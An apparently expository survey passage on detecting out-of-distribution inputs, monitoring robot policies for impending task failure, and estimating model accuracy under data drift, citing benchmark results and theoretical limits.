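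Researchers don't always agree on which unfamiliar inputs are "near" the training data and which are "far" from it. For networks trained on ImageNet, OpenOOD classifies the nature photographs of iNaturalist as far, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists them as near. Two papers' "near" results can therefore come from different datasets, so it is safer to compare scores on individual datasets.

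Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 existing detectors and PRISM on OpenOOD and two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD for medical images and ICONIC-444 for industrial inspection. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It shows the share of foreign images each detector missed at a 5% false alarm rate. MDS++ is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales the feature lists to the same length, which removes the effect of signal size.

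| Detector | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | MNIST digits (very far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 85.5% | 76.2% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| Energy | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.3% | 70.1% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| MDS++ | 69.5% | 60.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| PRISM | 82.7% | 70.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |

The feature-based detectors caught nearly all the handwritten digits and most of the textures, but missed well over half of the near images. If one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar and resembled those in NINCO, MDS++ would raise about 125 false alarms for each unfamiliar image it caught.

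Some of these misses result from flaws in the benchmark. When Krumpl and colleagues looked at the foreign images from SSB-Hard that PRISM accepted most confidently, they found a "hot air balloon" that the detector had matched to ImageNet's "balloon", and a "cruise liner" matched to "ocean liner". Another image was labeled "black olives" but showed a pizza, which is an ImageNet category. NINCO's images were chosen more carefully to avoid such overlap, so its miss rate of about 60% is better evidence that near cases are hard.

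A detector built on a very different model also missed more near cases than far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and its detector missed 61% of NINCO images but only 18% of Textures images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it missed 60% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.01% of MNIST digits. These numbers do not rank the method against PRISM because the underlying models differ.

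Even inputs very unlike the training data can be hard to detect. The energy detector missed every MNIST digit, and its AUROC on them was 0.16, far worse than guessing. With the ImageNet network, energy scores, where higher means more familiar, tended to be higher for handwritten digits than for ordinary photographs. This may have happened because the energy score adds up contributions from all 1,000 categories. If every logit is 1, the energy score is 7.9 and the top probability is only 0.001. If one logit is 7 and the other 999 are 0, the score is 7.6 and the top probability is 0.52. In the first case the network favors no category, yet the input gets the higher familiarity score. A detector that used only the highest logit reached an AUROC of 0.62 on the same digits, which fits this explanation. With a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score's AUROC on the digits was 0.94.

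Averaged over the three benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71 for the top probability, 0.64 for energy, 0.87 for Mahalanobis, 0.89 for MDS++ and 0.94 for PRISM. The simple output scores did especially badly on some specialised tasks, such as surgical video, where the top probability scored 0.40 and PRISM 0.93. PRISM's developers produced these results themselves, but they used one default configuration for PRISM and tuned many of the competing methods separately for each benchmark. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, PRISM's AUROC on the near images of CIFAR-10 was only 0.71, below the top probability's 0.78, but its results on far images offset this in the average.

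Giving a detector the right examples of unfamiliar images can help a great deal. One Mahalanobis detector combines several layers and uses such examples to set each layer's weight. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the medical benchmark but 0.54, close to chance, with the ImageNet network. Krumpl and colleagues treat its results with caution because a detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input may not work on another.

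Most of these tests involve classifying a whole picture, but a robot or car usually has to find separate objects within a scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tested scores of this kind with YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. With the top probability as the score, the system found 11% of the unknown objects in a near set and 5.7% of those in a far set. The energy score found about 3% in each. Results can be lower on far objects, even though they are less like the training data, because the scores apply only to boxes, and an object that gets no box can't be flagged.

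### When can a detector learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Better formulas might close some of these gaps, but some limits apply to any formula. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out some of them mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, the training examples come only from K known categories, but later inputs may come from elsewhere. The classifier can label any input as one of the K categories or as "unknown".

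Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar inputs have a weight α between 0 and 1, the overall risk is

R_α(h) = (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h).

Detection is learnable if some algorithm, using only familiar examples, approaches the lowest possible risk as the number of examples grows. It must do so for every situation in a chosen family, where a situation pairs a source of familiar inputs with a source of unfamiliar ones. Its distance from that minimum must also shrink at a rate that holds across the whole family. The algorithm has to succeed for every value of α, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, because nobody knows that share beforehand.

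Fang and colleagues proved that this requires a "linear condition". The lowest possible R_α must equal (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. This means the classifier must not have to trade accuracy on familiar inputs for accuracy on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

The condition can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs look exactly like 30% of unfamiliar ones, and all other inputs are easy to separate. The classifier's risk is 0.3α if it accepts the lookalikes and 0.2(1 − α) if it rejects them. Accepting is better when α is below 0.4, and rejecting is better above it. At 0.4, the risk is 0.12 either way. The linear condition would require a risk of zero there, because a classifier could get every familiar input right by accepting the lookalikes, or every unfamiliar one right by rejecting them. The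 training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, so the algorithm cannot find out which choice is better.

From this, Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn detection if the family includes every possible situation, except in the trivial case where the available classifiers all draw the same line between known and unknown. They also proved that detection can be unlearnable even in situations without any overlap, if the classifiers have limited flexibility, as measured by their VC dimension, and meet two other mild conditions.

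Training data alone may not be enough to tell whether an input comes from a new source. Suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. An input of 1.5 could be a rare case from the same source that the training set missed, or it could come from a new source. The training set is consistent with both explanations, so the detector has to rely on an assumption.

Each of the scores above depends on an assumption. The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each category forms a single cloud of the same shape around its mean, and the energy score assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits. An ensemble is useful only if its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and an autoencoder is useful only if it reconstructs them badly. When an assumption fails, as the energy score's did on handwritten digits, the detector can be worse than useless.

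The theory also identifies cases where detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks and sources that never overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has more than 7,000 digits, so the result gives little assurance for a training set of realistic size. A more useful conclusion from Fang and colleagues is that detection is learnable when the foreign images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, though they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. The benchmark results fit both conclusions fairly well.

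Later work has kept the impossibility results but narrowed what they imply. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapted the theory to commonly used measures and again proved that detection is impossible in some settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, which requires one guarantee to cover every case at the same rate, from a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. But the weaker guarantee may be less useful to an engineer, because the number of examples needed can depend on facts about the inputs that nobody knows in advance.

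### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and reject some correct answers, because a network can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and colleagues demonstrated this by brightening the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps. The network labelled 94% of the original pictures correctly, then 80%, 55% and 38% as brightness increased. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become "unfamiliar". A monitor that rejected every picture at the first brightening step would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

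One could call a set of images unfamiliar once the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But this definition applies to the set as a whole, so it works better for detecting a gradual decline over many inputs than for deciding whether a single image is unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They ran 54 tests, pairing each of three familiar datasets with nine foreign or altered ones and using two types of network. They could simulate a perfect detector because they knew where each image came from. When the foreign images showed new categories, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and those it missed were mistakes on familiar images. The results were worse with altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred ones or ones an attacker had modified to fool the network. In those tests,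 the detector also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure depends on how many foreign images the test contains. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of familiar images correctly, as the tested network did on CIFAR-10, and is given 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new categories. It makes 630 errors on the familiar images and gets all the new ones wrong, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new categories, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. In a system that rarely meets anything new, even a perfect detector would therefore miss most errors.

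Which monitor looks best can also depend on whether it has to detect foreign images or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks across all 54 tests. Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when an input's features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in catching foreign images. For the monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the one that gave the best result on each test. Engineers can't do this in practice, so these monitors would probably do worse in use.

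Scoring monitors by errors also suggests leaving misclassified pictures out of the data used to build them. The network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures it was trained on. A monitor that uses those pictures as examples of normal operation learns to accept features that led to errors. When Guérin and colleagues left such pictures out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were real in both cases. The gain was small but consistent, and it took almost no extra work.

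Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with that study, mention an earlier comparison in which several monitors performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. Krumpl and colleagues still use the older test of unfamiliarity, scoring detectors by how well they separate images of known categories from images of new ones. A network can't correctly label an image from a truly new category, so an alarm there does catch an error. But their scoring treats every image from a known category as one the detector should accept, even if the network mislabels it. It also counts a miss when the detector accepts the picture labelled "black olives" as a pizza, even though "pizza" is a reasonable answer.

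It can still make sense to raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs that the network happens to get right. The network's accuracy was measured on familiar data, so nobody knows how often it will be right on unfamiliar inputs. If a car's network was trained only on daytime images, a few correct answers at night don't show that the car can safely keep driving. An error-based test has a similar limit, because its result holds only for the mix of inputs it contains. Ferreira and colleagues recommend that the test include every threat that a safety analysis identifies. Reporting the miss rate separately for ordinary inputs, new categories and altered images would show engineers where the monitor is weak.

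## Can a robot detect that its task is going wrong?

A robot that puts a cup on a shelf makes hundreds of small movements, and the cup may fall because of an error that built up over many of them, so a monitor has no single answer to accept or reject. Roboticists call the program that chooses the movements a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position into motor commands. Such a model typically plans a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the model plans again from new images.

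These policies fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 80–90% on tasks from the training data and 30–60% on new ones. The monitor has to raise its alarm while the robot can still stop, replan or call a person, so warning time matters as much as accuracy.

As with single images, an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated two mobile robots closing a box whose size and proportions had been changed beyond the range of the training data. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three monitors scored how different each situation looked from the familiar runs, and they raised false alarms on essentially all of those successes.

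### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Engineers can set a monitor's alarm threshold from successful runs alone, using a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs. The engineers record the highest suspicion score in each run, since an alarm at any moment counts as an alarm for the whole run, and sort the 99 values from smallest to largest. With n runs and a false alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

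k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because, if the next successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance. The engineers don't have to assume anything about the shape of the distribution of scores.

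The engineers need at least 19 runs to limit false alarms to 5%. With only ten, k is ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11, and there is no 11th score. Setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores limits false alarms only to one in 11, or about 9%. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10%.

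This calculation doesn't use failed runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would still keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss 95% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require failed runs. Those runs would have to resemble future failures, which is much harder to arrange.

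Scores may also vary during a normal run, for example when the gripper touches an object. A functional band allows for this by following the average score over time, and it is wide enough that only the chosen share of successful runs should ever leave it. Setting a separate 5% threshold for each moment would cause more false alarms, because each run would have many chances to cross one. With 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) would cause a false alarm.

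Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared the two approaches on simulated runs of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Separate thresholds raised alarms earlier in failed runs, on average 15% of the way through instead of 45%, but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.62.

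### Inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, combines two detectors. The first, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap in time. If a policy plans eight actions and the robot carries out four before replanning, the last four actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. A working policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not keep switching between them. Because the policy chooses partly at random, STAC samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the old and new samples. It sums these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a conformal threshold.

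A policy can also be consistently wrong, for instance if it puts an object in the wrong place or stops moving. To detect this, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The prompt includes the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies the run as normal or failing. When the model was GPT-4o, it took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for a robot that has stalled.

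In the box-closing simulation, with thresholds set from 50 successful runs, STAC detected 99% of failures with a 6% false alarm rate. The vision-language model detected 77% with a 9% false alarm rate, and the two together detected all of them with a 13% false alarm rate. Many of those failures involved erratic movement, which STAC is well suited to detecting. In other simulated tests, where the robots mostly failed to make progress, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

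Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs. Sentinel caught all ten failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, and raised one false alarm. The result is encouraging, but ten failures is a small sample. A monitor that misses 26% of failures would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20. The thresholds came from only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms.

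In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes these methods as detecting "impending failures". The 2024 paper more cautiously states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. The unfamiliar conditions in that paper were new object sizes and positions, not new tasks.

STAC did less well when other researchers applied it to more general policies. Gu and colleagues tested it in simulation on tasks held out of training and found an AUROC of 0.85 with the policy π0-FAST but 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, with the related π0. They sampled ten plans per step instead of the original 256, which may explain part of the weakness. But the gap between the two policies suggests that inconsistent plans are a sign of failure in some policies and normal in others.

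### Reading the policy's internal signals

SAFE checks for failure by passing signals from the policy's last internal layer through a network of only one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. This small network is trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Because the policy already computes the internal signals, SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

The idea came from plots of those signals for π0-FAST, in which Gu and colleagues saw that failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the signals entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot. If failures look alike across tasks, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

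SAFE detected failures fairly well on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulations with several policies, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on the training tasks and 0.78 and 0.77 on held-out tasks. The policies' own output probabilities gave AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.62 on the held-out tasks. With a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC fell from 0.80 on the training tasks to 0.67 on the held-out tasks, and in one simulator it fell from 0.88 to 0.53.

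Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm and held out three tasks. The simpler version of SAFE separated failures from successes better than any other method they tried. But in the two failed runs they illustrate, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Training such a detector is hard because people usually label only the outcome of a run. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when it puts the carrot in a bowl, but SAFE's training labels every moment of that run as failing. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the detector to give at least one moment of a failed run a higher failure score than any moment of a successful run. They also train it to score moments after the sharpest rise in a failed run higher than those before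 it. They report up to 11.7% better balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier, without anyone marking when each failure began.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid failed runs altogether. Their probe is a weighted sum of the policy's internal signals that estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Successful demonstrations provide the training labels automatically, since the remaining share at step t of a run of length T is 1 − t/T. If successful runs last μ steps on average and the probe's estimate is r, the suspicion score is

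s = r − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose μ is 200. At step 100, half the task should remain, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3. If the run is still going at step 300, the expected remainder is −0.5, and even an estimate of 0.1 gives a score of 0.6. Time alone therefore raises the score, which helps detect a stuck robot but can also trigger the alarm for a slow robot that is about to succeed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated demonstrations for the policy π0.5 and tested it on 600 runs of six tasks, half of them failures. Its AUROC for whole runs was 0.91. The two versions of SAFE scored 0.93 and 0.92, but their training data also included 300 failed runs. The next table shows the share of failures that each monitor had detected by different points in the run, at a 5% false alarm rate. Robometer is a vision-language model that estimates task progress from video,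 and for this comparison it was given extra training on the same tasks.

| Monitor | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The simpler version of SAFE caught the most failures by the end of a run but the fewest by the halfway point. An engineer who chose a monitor by its AUROC over whole runs would get the one that gives the least warning. Even the best monitor in the table missed nearly a quarter of the failures.

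The results on a real arm were more uneven. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of six tasks, half of them failures, and scored the monitors moment by moment. The Progress Probe's AUROC was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the robot's actions are normal, and that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the internal signals barely change. They report an average of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of any monitor, but its six task scores average 0.72. With so few runs per task, the ranking of the monitors is uncertain.

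### Learning only from success

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, also learns only from successful runs. It scores how far a new run departs from them, rather than estimating progress. Its developers argue that nobody can list every way a robot might fail, so a monitor should not depend on examples of failure.

One of its scores uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the developers train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The two outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs, which the second network wasn't trained on. Another score, logpZO, uses a network that models how likely a set of signals is in a successful run. A conformal band then sets the threshold.

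In simulation, the best balanced accuracy of FAIL-Detect's scores averaged about 76%. For example, a monitor that caught 70% of failures with an 18% false alarm rate would reach that figure. The tests included 150 runs of a task called Square under familiar conditions. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have finished. This leaves some time to respond, but the robot may already have failed by then.

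FAIL-Detect did much worse on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained each monitor on three of their six simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The table shows the AUROC for whole runs.

| Monitor | Learns from failed runs | All tasks in training | Tasks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
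| SAFE, version with memory | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| FAIL-Detect, internal signals | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect, camera images | No | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| STAC | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A new task looks unlike the old successes even when the robot does it well, so a high unfamiliarity score may reflect novelty rather than failure. Park and colleagues saw a similar drop with OpenVLA, where logpZO's balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 on training tasks to 0.55 on new ones. The lack of failed runs in training can't be the whole explanation, because the Progress Probe also learned only from successes and did almost as well on new tasks. Checking whether the robot is behind schedule seems to carry over to new tasks better than checking whether its behavior looks unusual. But on the real arm, FAIL-Detect's score from internal signals was 0.69 both with and without the tested task in training, so the drop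 in simulation may overstate the problem.

### Predicting where an action will lead

An alarm that depends on the current image can come only after something visible has changed. ReAP, from Liu and colleagues, also evaluates the actions that the policy has proposed but the robot has not yet carried out. Its developers build it in two stages:

1. They train a detector that compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers and computes a risk from it. The target risk is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one in a failed run.
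2. They freeze the detector and train a predictor. It takes the current list and the proposed actions and estimates what the list will be after those actions, usually ten steps later. The frozen detector then computes a risk from the estimate.

ReAP raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. To check whether the predictor uses the proposed actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

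ReAP was tested on 150 simulated runs for each of two policies, with a false alarm limit of 15% for each of the two parts.

| | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught by both parts | 41 | 38 |
| Caught only by the predictor | 17 | 4 |
| Caught only by the detector | 4 | 9 |
| Missed | 13 of 75 | 9 of 60 |
| False alarms | 21 of 75 | 3 of 90 |

The miss rates were 17% and 15%. The false alarm rate was 3% with π0 but 28% with OpenVLA, almost twice the 15% limit. That limit applies to each part separately, so the combined rate can reach 30% if the two parts raise false alarms on different runs. With OpenVLA, the separate rates were 17% and 19%, a little above the limit, which can easily happen when the thresholds come from only about 50 runs.

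To measure warning time, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. On average across several false alarm limits, ReAP's alarms came 8% of the run's length before that point with OpenVLA and 5% with π0. Failed runs lasted 535 frames, so the alarms came about 43 and 24 frames ahead. These averages leave out failures that ReAP missed, and the model's estimates of when failures began are only approximate.

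Early alarms are also easy to get if false alarms don't matter. With π0, Diff-DAgger, a method that measures the policy's uncertainty about its actions, warned earlier than ReAP and caught 99% of failures. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.53, which means it raised false alarms on about 93% of successful runs.

Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each planning step. On three simulated tasks held out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when training included all the tasks. The researchers set the thresholds using runs of the held-out tasks, so ReAP might do worse on a task with no earlier runs.

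### Predicting misbehaviour in driving simulators

Researchers in automated driving studied this problem before vision-language-action models existed. SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues published in 2020, monitors a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. Its suspicion score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. Unlike a conformal threshold, this threshold gives the chosen false alarm rate only if the curve fits the largest errors well.

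The researchers added rain, fog, snow and darkness to the simulator and reported that SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. ThirdEye, a 2022 system from some of the same researchers, uses maps of which parts of the image influence the steering, and reportedly predicted 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds ahead. These are the longest warning times, so typical ones may be shorter.

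*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* proposes a monitor that directly forecasts a safety measure, such as the distance to another vehicle, so it doesn't need to assume that danger looks unusual. Simulator tests that add bad weather favour monitors that detect unusual images, because the unusual images and the crashes then occur together.

### What staged failures cannot show

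Simulators let researchers collect hundreds of failures without breaking anything. A useful product would fail much less often, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. In the box-closing test, about a third of the runs failed, and roughly 79% of Sentinel's alarms were real. If one run in 100 failed and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 7% of the alarms would be real.

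The rates measured in these tests might not hold elsewhere, because researchers choose tasks on which the policy fails often enough to study. Gu and colleagues left out a can-picking task because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose simulated tasks with success rates between 20% and 83%. As a policy improves, its developers will probably remove common failures first, such as missed grasps, and the remaining failures may look quite different. Tests with moved or resized objects also can't show how a monitor would respond to a worn gripper or a child reaching for a cup.

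Detectors can do better or worse on real robots than in simulation. Sentinel's vision-language model did better on the real chair than in the box-closing simulation, possibly because real images are closer to its training data. SAFE and the Progress Probe had lower moment-by-moment scores on Bhardwaj and colleagues' real arm than in simulation. Gu and colleagues say it isn't clear how well a detector trained in simulation would transfer to a real robot.

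Recorded runs also can't show whether an alarm would have helped. Liu and colleagues logged ReAP's alarms on their real robot but let it continue, so that they could compare every monitor on the same runs. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how many failures the robot would have avoided by stopping at the alarm. Stopping may not be enough, since a robot holding a stack of plates still has to put them down.

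## Can a system track its own error rate without knowing the right answers?

A monitor that judges each input or run separately can miss a slow decline. If software that reads chest X-rays was right for 90% of patients last year and 85% this year, no single X-ray will look alarming. To notice the change, a monitor has to follow the whole stream of cases. It could count errors if it had the right answers, but in a hospital those may arrive weeks or months later, and for some patients they never arrive.

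When the right answers are unavailable, engineers use indirect checks. A drift test checks whether recent cases differ from those of a reference period. In accuracy estimation, engineers try to work out the current error rate, usually from the model's confidence.

### Comparing recent cases with a reference period

Data drift is a systematic change in a system's inputs over time. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by comparing 200 reference X-rays with 200 recent ones. Their test turns each image into a list of numbers, then transforms the lists so that each group's average will also reflect the spread and shape of its data. It then averages the transformed lists within each group and computes the squared distance between the two averages. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

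Two groups of X-rays will always differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the test shuffles the 400 images into two random groups of 200 and recomputes the distance, 999 times in all. If b of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. With b = 19, the p-value is 0.02, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the test raises an alarm. Running such a test monthly would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the tests were independent.

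The numbers can describe the image, the model's internal features or its outputs. Outputs are the easiest to compare because the software computes them anyway. For example, the monitor might detect that the share of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" has risen from 8% to 15%. But the increase could mean that more patients have pneumonia or that the software is making more mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

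The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence. If its confidence averages 87% over 1,000 recent cases, the estimated accuracy is 87%. This estimate is right only if the model is still calibrated. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that networks calibrated on their original data generally lose calibration on data from a new source.

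Their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, needs labelled cases only from the reference period. Suppose the model was right on 90% of 1,000 such cases. The engineers choose a threshold t so that 10% of these cases have a confidence below t, matching the error rate. If 16% of recent cases fall below the same t, the method estimates an accuracy of 84%. The estimate is right as long as the share of cases below t equals the share the model gets wrong, even if they aren't the same cases.

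Garg and colleagues developed a way to estimate a system's error rate without the right answers. They tested it on image and text datasets that included blurred pictures, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers also proved that every such method, including theirs, must fail on some kinds of change.

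### Identical inputs, different right answers

In a simplified example, a disease shows up on an X-ray as a hazy patch, and the software reports the disease whenever it finds one. In the reference period, 170 of every 1,000 patients have a patch, and later 310 do. The table gives three possible explanations for the rise.

| | Disease, patch | Disease, no patch | No disease, patch | No disease, no patch | Accuracy |
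|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 89% |
| The disease has become more common | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 | 87% |
| Patches are more common but mean the same as before | 146 | 17 | 164 | 673 | 82% |
| Another illness now causes patches too | 80 | 20 | 230 | 670 | 75% |

If the patch is all that matters in the image, the software's inputs, outputs and confidence are the same in each of the last three rows. A monitor that has only this information must give the same estimate in all three cases, even with more X-rays, so it will be wrong in at least two of them.

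Garg and colleagues proved this in general. Let p_s(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and right answers in the reference period, p_t(x) the distribution of inputs now, and p_t(y|x) the probability that each answer is right for a given input now. Even someone who knew p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) exactly could work out the current accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions allowed only one p_t(y|x). If they allowed two, some classifier would be more accurate under one than under the other. Measuring accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier for the new data.

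An estimate can still be valid under one of these assumptions:

- **The same input still means the same thing.** The chance of each answer for a given input has not changed, and the reference data cover every kind of input that now arrives. Engineers can then weight each reference case by p_t(x)/p_s(x) and add up the weighted errors. Researchers call this covariate shift, and it gives 82% in the example.
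- **Each condition still looks the same.** Only the number of people who have it has changed. The weights are then p_t(y)/p_s(y), which engineers can work out from the inputs. This is label shift, and it gives 87%.
- **The model is still calibrated on the new cases.** Its average confidence then equals its accuracy.
- **The old confidence threshold still works.** The share of cases below it still equals the error rate, as Average Thresholded Confidence requires.
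- **Accuracy falls with the size of the change in a known way.** Engineers can fit a line relating the two, but they need labelled data from several other sources, and the new source has to follow the same line.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption about how the data have changed, but cannot confirm it. Outside evidence may help. For example, public reports of an epidemic would make label shift, a change in how common each diagnosis is, plausible at a hospital. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most estimation methods assume that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, and researchers have mainly studied them under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, several changes may happen at once, as when a hospital receives a new group of patients while its scanner is badly adjusted.

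*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's accuracy from confidence scores that it calibrates separately for each diagnosis. MOVAL is meant mainly for medical images taken under changed conditions. Its developers say it can help people decide whether to use a model but cannot guarantee safety.

### What drift tests caught in chest X-rays

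In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used a network to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and ran drift tests on the images, on the network's outputs and on both together.

COVID-19 was a real change, and the combined test detected both its arrival and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Meanwhile the network's AUROC, here the chance that it ranks an X-ray with a finding above one without, stayed almost flat. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, which is reasonable if the alarm leads someone to check the model again. But the alarm would have been misleading as a measure of the error rate. The labels used as right answers were also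 uncertain, since a program had extracted them from radiologists' reports and drift could affect that program too.

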